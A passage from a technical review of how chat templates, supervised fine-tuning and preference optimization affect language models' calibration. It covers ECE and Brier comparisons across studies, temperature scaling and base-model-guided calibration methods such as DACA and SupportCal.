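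Some of the 2.7 points may come from the prompt's wording, which changed along with the template. The plain version introduced a multiple-choice question "with answer", while the chat version told the model to answer the question. Neither version included solved examples. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that a conversation layout made little difference once the prompt had five solved examples, so the template might matter less in the five-example tests common in this literature. That study also contradicts Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' statement that all previous studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format.

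A second way of measuring confidence gave a similar result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model the options one at a time, asked whether each was correct, and took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. By this measure, tuning added 17.6 points to average ECE and the template added 1.6. But the template improved calibration in three of the six models, so its effect was less consistent than tuning's.

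They attribute the template's harm to an "ownership bias", meaning that models are more confident in answers that appear as their own. To test this, they placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, average confidence that it was correct was 15.8 points higher, and ECE was 9.8 points higher. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so layout alone caused this large effect. But ownership bias doesn't explain the results for answer letters, because the researchers read the letters' probabilities before the model had given any answer.

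### Near-certain errors under a plain prompt

Huang and colleagues counted factual errors made with a confidence of at least 0.95 and also tested instruct models without their templates. The counts below are out of 22,267 questions.

| Model | Base | Instruct, template | Instruct, plain prompt | Plain prompt compared with base | Share of the added errors that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times | 51% |
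| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times | 34% |

With the plain prompt, the instruct models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many near-certain errors as their base models. Huang and colleagues infer that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence.

The counts support a weaker conclusion. In the Llama and Qwen models, changing the prompt removed most of the increase in errors over the base model. If the effects multiply instead of adding, the rise that remained, measured on a logarithmic scale, is 80% of the total for Mistral, 50% for Llama and 61% for Qwen. A substantial part of the increase remains under both methods, but whether it is more than half depends on the model and on whether the effects are treated as adding or multiplying.

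The appendix shows that the prompts differed in more than the template, although the main text describes the plain prompt as identical to the base model's. The base model's prompt had an instruction to answer with only the entity's name, followed by two solved examples. The instruct model's plain prompt had only the question, with "Q:" and "A:" as labels. Its templated prompt had the instruction but no examples.

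Removing the template therefore also removed the request for a short answer. Without that request, an instruct model may give longer answers, which changes the average token probability used to measure its confidence. This could explain some of the drop from 637 errors to 108 in the Llama model. With the base model's full prompt, the instruct models might have made more or fewer near-certain errors.

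The base counts are uncertain too. Using the base counts from the paper's main results (97 for Mistral and 50 for Qwen3 8B) would change the ratio of plain-prompt to base counts from 13.7 to 8.9 for Mistral and from 4.1 to 7.6 for Qwen3 8B.

Across the two studies, all nine instruct models were worse calibrated than their base models even without a template, so the prompt can't explain all of the damage. In most of the ECE comparisons, it accounts for less than half. The remaining damage can't be attributed specifically to SFT or to preference optimization, because these are official instruct models.

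### How training gives the template its effect

The template's effect itself comes largely from training. A base model has had little or no training to treat the markers as the start of an assistant's reply, and it learns to do so through tuning on thousands of templated conversations. Testing a tuned model with a plain prompt therefore shows how far the effects of tuning extend beyond the template.

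*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured how chat templates affect the variety of a model's output, but not its calibration. It compared the outputs of five tuned models given the same instructions with and without a chat template. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task, including eight of the nine tasks for the Tülu 3 checkpoint after SFT. That checkpoint had no preference stage, so SFT is enough to make a model respond differently to its template.

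The template also lowered the entropy of the next token early in the reply, where an answer letter would be. To find which part was responsible, Yun and colleagues replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, then with the words "user" and "assistant", and then removed all structure. Replacing the markers helped only a little. Even the plain role labels kept the output less varied than a bare instruction did, so a prompt that labels the speakers isn't a clean control.

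They then tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the Tülu 3 SFT data, once with the template and once without. On questions from Natural Questions, the model tuned with the template had a diversity score of 0.50 when prompted with the template and 0.67 when prompted without it. The model tuned without the template scored 0.72. On MMLU, the model tuned with the template was almost equally accurate with it (48.7%) and without it (48.8%). Removing the template therefore does not necessarily make a tuned model less accurate on MMLU, which is a common worry about this kind of test.

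The words already in a reply can narrow what a model writes next, even without tuning. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B write replies, and inserted a word from a smaller instruct model wherever the base model gave no next word a high probability. After a few such words, mostly near the start, the base model's own output became much more predictable. They suggest that tuning mainly steers models toward opening words such as "Sure", which lead to predictable text that the base model could already produce. This may explain part of the lower entropy in long replies, but not overconfidence in an answer letter that the model writes first.

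Other changes of format have had less effect. Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section to stop the OLMo 3 Think models from reasoning before they answered, and tested this after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. The final answers hardly became more varied at any stage, although accuracy fell on many tasks. So the loss of variety was in the weights, at least as far as the reasoning format was concerned.

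### The missing test

Karouzos and colleagues tested every checkpoint in both formats, and the same design would suit calibration. A researcher would take one series, such as Tülu 3, and run each model on MMLU with and without the chat template, keeping the wording and the solved examples the same. *LLM DNA* (2025) and similar work already compare models this way for other purposes. *LLM DNA* uses models' outputs to predict whether they are related. Its predictions were 1–3% more accurate without templates, and it describes leaving them out as the fairer way to compare chat and base models.

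The test needs no new training. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists downloadable checkpoints for the Zephyr, Tülu and OLMo series.

The base model's response to unfamiliar markers may mean little. Plain role labels would give it a conversation layout that appears in ordinary text. The researcher should also report the total probability on the answer letters for every model and prompt. Otherwise, a change in the model's uncertainty about the answer format could be mistaken for a change in calibration.

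If ECE rose after SFT only inside the template, SFT would have taught the model to be overconfident in conversation while leaving its plain-text probabilities largely intact. The template would not explain the increase if ECE rose under both prompts. The same comparison after DPO would show whether preference optimization adds separate overconfidence or strengthens the model's response to the template. He and colleagues tested Zephyr and AlpacaFarm with plain prompts but not with the template, so their results can't show how much of the overconfidence users see in chat comes from each stage.

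## Whether one temperature can undo the damage

If a training stage makes every probability more extreme by the same rule, a developer can undo the damage afterwards with a single temperature. But a stage may also leave the model as confident in its doubtful answers as in its reliable ones, and no temperature can restore that distinction.

The usual adjustment is temperature scaling, which divides every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $\tau$ before the model turns logits into probabilities:

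$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a constant $\tau$, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and a training stage raises each to the power 2.5. After rescaling, the top option has 0.65 and the others have 0.12 each. A temperature of 2.5 restores the original probabilities. Neither step changes the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. Developers normally choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out questions with known answers.

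### Equal confidence in right and wrong answers

Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions, half easy and half hard, and the model is calibrated on both halves before training. Training then raises its confidence to 0.95 on every question without changing its answers.

| | Confidence, easy half | Confidence, hard half | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.170 |
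| After training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.273 |
| With a temperature of about 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 |

The temperature brings ECE back to zero, but the model's confidence no longer shows which questions are hard. No temperature can restore this information, because answers with equal confidence still have equal confidence after scaling. Because of this loss, the Brier score stays above its original value. A low ECE after temperature scaling is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence still shows which answers are doubtful. The Brier score and ROC-AUC are better tests.

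*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports a real case close to this, though for confidence that a model states in words. The best temperature for a model trained with RLVR was about 47.9 on MedQA, a medical test. It compressed stated confidences of 0.5 to 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62 but kept their order, so it didn't help decide which questions the model should decline to answer.

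With more than two options, a temperature can somewhat change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 to two options on one question and almost nothing to the rest, while on another question it assigns 0.65 to one option and 0.117 to each of three others. At a temperature of 2, the top confidences become 0.55 and 0.44, so the first question now has the higher confidence.

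### What the KL optimum predicts

The best model under a KL penalty can be sharpened evenly or unevenly. In the earlier two-answer example, where the reward tracked correctness and $\beta$ was 0.1, confidences of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 rose to 0.92, 0.992 and 0.999. A single temperature of 5.7 turns these back into 0.60, 0.70 and 0.79. When the SFT model's confidence is $c$, the two answers' rewards differ by $2c - 1$, which is roughly half the log-odds of $c$ as long as $c$ isn't extreme. Adding $(2c-1)/\beta$ to the log-odds therefore roughly multiplies them by $1 + 1/(2\beta)$, and a temperature of about that size nearly reverses the change.

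Rewards in practice may not follow such a convenient pattern. Suppose a reward model favours the likelier answer by the same 0.2 on every question. The log-odds then rise by 2 everywhere, which takes 0.60 to 0.92 and 0.80 to 0.97. Restoring the first confidence requires a temperature of 5.9, while restoring the second requires only 2.4. Using 5.9 for both would lower the 0.97 to 0.64 instead of its original 0.80. No single temperature can restore both, but a more flexible correction could, because the questions are still in the right order by confidence.

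### Temperatures fitted with labels

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried temperature scaling on an RLHF model trained to be helpful and harmless, as a quick experiment in a study mainly of base models. The model looked very badly calibrated at first, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three different evaluations. They warned that "more intensive RL training might distort calibration" in ways that a temperature couldn't fix. For this experiment, they showed only calibration curves and didn't test an SFT model for comparison.

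Xiao and colleagues used temperature scaling as a baseline for their calibration-aware fine-tuning. They chose each model's temperature by minimizing ECE on held-out questions from the three datasets used for fine-tuning and applied it unchanged to ARC-Challenge.

| Model | ECE, same question sets | ECE, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 → 0.113 | 0.121 → 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 → 0.060 | 0.085 → 0.022 |
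| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 → 0.067 | 0.133 → 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 → 0.080 | 0.132 → 0.099 |

On average, the temperature removed 54% of the calibration error on the familiar question sets and 35% on ARC-Challenge, but the ARC-Challenge results varied widely between models. The error for Tülu 3 and Vicuna fell by at least as large a proportion there as on the familiar sets, while OLMo 2's fell by only an eighth.

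On the familiar datasets, fine-tuning gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling, but temperature scaling left all four models better calibrated when the measure included all four answer options (0.034 against 0.058 for Tülu 3, for example). On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning was better for three of the four models.

### Why a temperature may not transfer

Jin and colleagues call temperature scaling "inherently domain-dependent" and suggest three reasons: one parameter may not be enough, a fixed model may have no temperature that suits every task, and the fit may depend too much on the labels of one dataset. But a single temperature of 2.5 worked for Kadavath and colleagues, at least on their three evaluations.

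In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a temperature fitted on one set of factual questions works on another, using four sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD). They asked for free-form answers and used the average probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ECE was on average 0.089 higher when the temperature came from a different question set. They attribute this to differences in accuracy between the sets. A temperature that lowers typical confidence to 70% suits a set where the model is right 70% of the time, but leaves it overconfident on a set where it is right 40% of the time.

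Post-training may not be responsible for all of this, because the base model's calibration also varied widely between question sets. When Tan and colleagues had the Llama base model score the instruct model's answers, the base model's probabilities had an ECE of 0.031 on TriviaQA, 0.246 on Natural Questions and 0.296 on SQuAD.

### Fitting the temperature to the base model

Since base models are often well calibrated, a developer can use one instead of labelled answers to fit the temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, measured by KL divergence. Their method, DACA, uses only questions on which the two models pick the same answer. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence is in a different answer, and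 including those questions can push the fitted temperature toward infinity.

The exact condition for this appears in a later paper by a separate group, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*. For a single question with $k$ options, base probabilities $p_i$ and tuned logits $z_i$, the best temperature is infinite when

$$\sum_i p_i z_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i z_i.$$

Suppose the tuned logits are 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the base model gives those options probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The average of the tuned logits is 0.6 when weighted by the base probabilities and 0.75 when unweighted. Because the weighted average is lower, the fit keeps raising the temperature without limit. The 2025 paper gives a simpler rule, that the temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below $1/k$. This rule can fail with four options. If the tuned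 logits are 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the base model puts 0.24 on the first option and 0.76 on the second, the weighted average is 2.92 and the unweighted average is 1.48. The best temperature is therefore finite, even though the base model gives the tuned model's choice a probability below $1/4$.

DACA's most useful result for the dispute over stages comes from the Tülu 3 series, where Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each checkpoint on MedMCQA.

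| Checkpoint | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| RLVR | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO raised ECE by about 10 points over the SFT model, and RLVR raised it very little further. With one temperature fitted per checkpoint, the three models became nearly indistinguishable, even by the Brier score. If their accuracy was similar, the DPO model's confidence was as informative about which answers were doubtful as the SFT model's, and nearly all of the extra overconfidence on this test came from sharpening, which a temperature can remove. However, the comparison does not include accuracy for each stage. If accuracy rose after DPO, that should have lowered the Brier score and could have masked some loss of information.

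The comparison also leaves out the base model, so it can't show whether SFT had already destroyed information. The researchers don't list the fitted temperatures either, which would show how strongly each stage sharpened the probabilities. In the best-of-eight experiment by Parikh and colleagues, DPO made confidence a worse guide to the right answer, which is a reason for caution about DPO in general.

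On MMLU, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. This reduced the final Tülu 3 model's average ECE from 0.200 to 0.086, or to 0.085 when they used labelled answers for the fitting. Much of the remaining error may be due to chance, because some subjects have only about 100 test questions. With so few questions spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of around 0.1.

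Discarding disagreements removes a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, tuned models disagreed with their base models on a median of 29% of questions in MedMCQA and 47% in MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems. Restoring about half of those questions to the fit improved calibration, but restoring all of them removed most of the benefit. The method therefore gives a disagreement more weight when the tuned model's answer is also plausible under its base model and other base models. Across 12 tuned models, its average ECE on MedMCQA was 0.051, compared with 0.067 for DACA.

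Some of these corrections are very large, such as Gemma 3 4B's drop in ECE from 0.504 to 0.029. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, an initial ECE that high means it got at least half of the questions wrong. A temperature could produce a similar final ECE by lowering nearly every confidence to the model's overall accuracy, so the result doesn't establish that Gemma was still more confident in its correct answers than in its incorrect ones.

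### What remains in the hidden states

Tan and colleagues looked for lost information in the tuned model's final-layer activation vector, $h$. They trained a linear map, $Wh + b$, to predict the base model's activations for the same text. The base model's output layer then converts the predicted activations into probabilities. Training the map requires questions but not correct answers, and the tuned model still writes its answers as usual.

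The table shows Brier scores for the tuned models' answers under four measures of confidence. The temperature was fitted to labelled answers for TriviaQA and set using DACA for MMLU, where fitting to labelled answers worked strangely badly for two of the models.

| Test | Tuned model | No correction | One temperature | Linear map | Scored by the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.185 | 0.172 |
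| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.312 | 0.185 | 0.192 | 0.179 |
| TriviaQA | OLMo 2 7B | 0.247 | 0.194 | 0.197 | 0.195 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.215 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.147 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.261 | 0.162 | 0.166 | 0.147 |
| MMLU | OLMo 2 7B | 0.276 | 0.190 | 0.177 | 0.172 |

On TriviaQA, a single temperature did about as well as the base model's own probabilities, so there is little sign that tuning did lasting damage. On MMLU, the base model's Brier scores were better in all three cases, by 0.015 to 0.033. For Llama, ECE was low with either correction (0.047 with the temperature and 0.038 with the base model), so most of the difference in Brier score must come from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. That difference is the best evidence here of damage that a temperature can't undo.

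But a base model's score for a tuned model's answer may help simply because it comes from a second model, even if the tuned model's own confidence separates correct from incorrect answers as well as it did before tuning. A researcher could settle this by comparing the ROC-AUC of each model's confidence in its own answers.

The linear map came close to the base model's MMLU score for Llama and OLMo 2. Tan and colleagues infer that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in post-training and remains in the model's internal states. That seems right, but for Llama the map's matrix $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, whereas temperature scaling adjusts a single number.

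The map also reduced ECE at every stage of OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA, from 0.163 to 0.058 after SFT, from 0.196 to 0.027 after DPO, and from 0.212 to 0.031 after RLVR. DPO and RLVR made the uncorrected model more overconfident, but the map worked at least as well after them as after SFT.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on DACA, compared the layers of base and tuned models in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*. They converted each layer's activations into probabilities for the answer letters. When Llama 3.1 8B and its instruct version chose the same MMLU answer, their probabilities stayed close through most of the layers, and the instruct model ended up more confident. The probabilities diverged sharply at one intermediate layer when the models chose different answers.

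The first pattern resembles simple sharpening, and the second is a change in how the model reaches its answer. The proposed remedy still fits only one temperature, partly by matching how the two models' preference for an answer develops across the layers. It lowered the Llama model's ECE on MMLU from 0.108 to 0.029, compared with 0.078 for DACA and 0.015 for a temperature fitted with labels. But a better temperature can't reverse the split between the models, because the tuned model's answers all stay the same.

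### Repeated training

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) provide evidence on how the strength of training affects the two kinds of damage. They had Qwen3 1.7B, a released chat model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, then trained it on its own answers with SFT. They did this for five rounds, with two passes over the answers in each, and tested the model on 600 MMLU questions.

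The starting model was right 57% of the time, with an average confidence of 96%. Because confidence had little room to rise, the researchers first fitted a temperature of about 10.5, which cut ECE from 0.391 to 0.074, and then kept it fixed. After five rounds, the overconfidence gap had grown by about 5 points, while ROC-AUC had barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.704. Refitting the temperature could therefore correct most of the change.

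Accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. ROC-AUC gives every pair of right and wrong answers equal weight, so it can fail to show a loss concentrated among the most confident answers, which users are most likely to trust.

Training on its own answers doesn't have to sharpen a model. If the answers are exact samples from the model's distribution, the average update is zero:

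$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\bigr] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0.$$

Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two departures from this ideal: the model trained on each answer twice, and the sampling method left out unlikely tokens. They tested the effect of repeated training by changing the number of passes.

| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Overconfidence gap after five rounds |
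|---|---|---|
| Two passes over all answers | 79.5% | +4.9 points |
| Two passes over half the answers | 88.1% | −0.3 points |
| One pass over all answers | 94.4% | −1.7 points |

The last two runs had the same number of training steps, but the single-pass run kept more entropy, so repetition has an effect separate from the amount of training. This supports the earlier argument that repeated passes make SFT harmful. However, the setting is narrow, since the runs trained a small chat model on its own answers. Replacing half of those answers with the correct ones supplied with the questions made the model underconfident by 19 points. A new temperature, fitted without labels, reduced its ECE from 0.192 to 0.074.

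The strength of preference optimization also depends on $\beta$. By the rough formula above, cutting $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05 should raise the temperature needed from 3.5 to 11. When Huang, Li and colleagues made the same change in their DPO experiments, the logit margin on test questions grew by only about 7%. Their runs probably stopped well short of the optimum, and the formula strictly applies only to answers that earn a reward. Their ten-pass run also lost accuracy, and changing the temperature cannot restore it.
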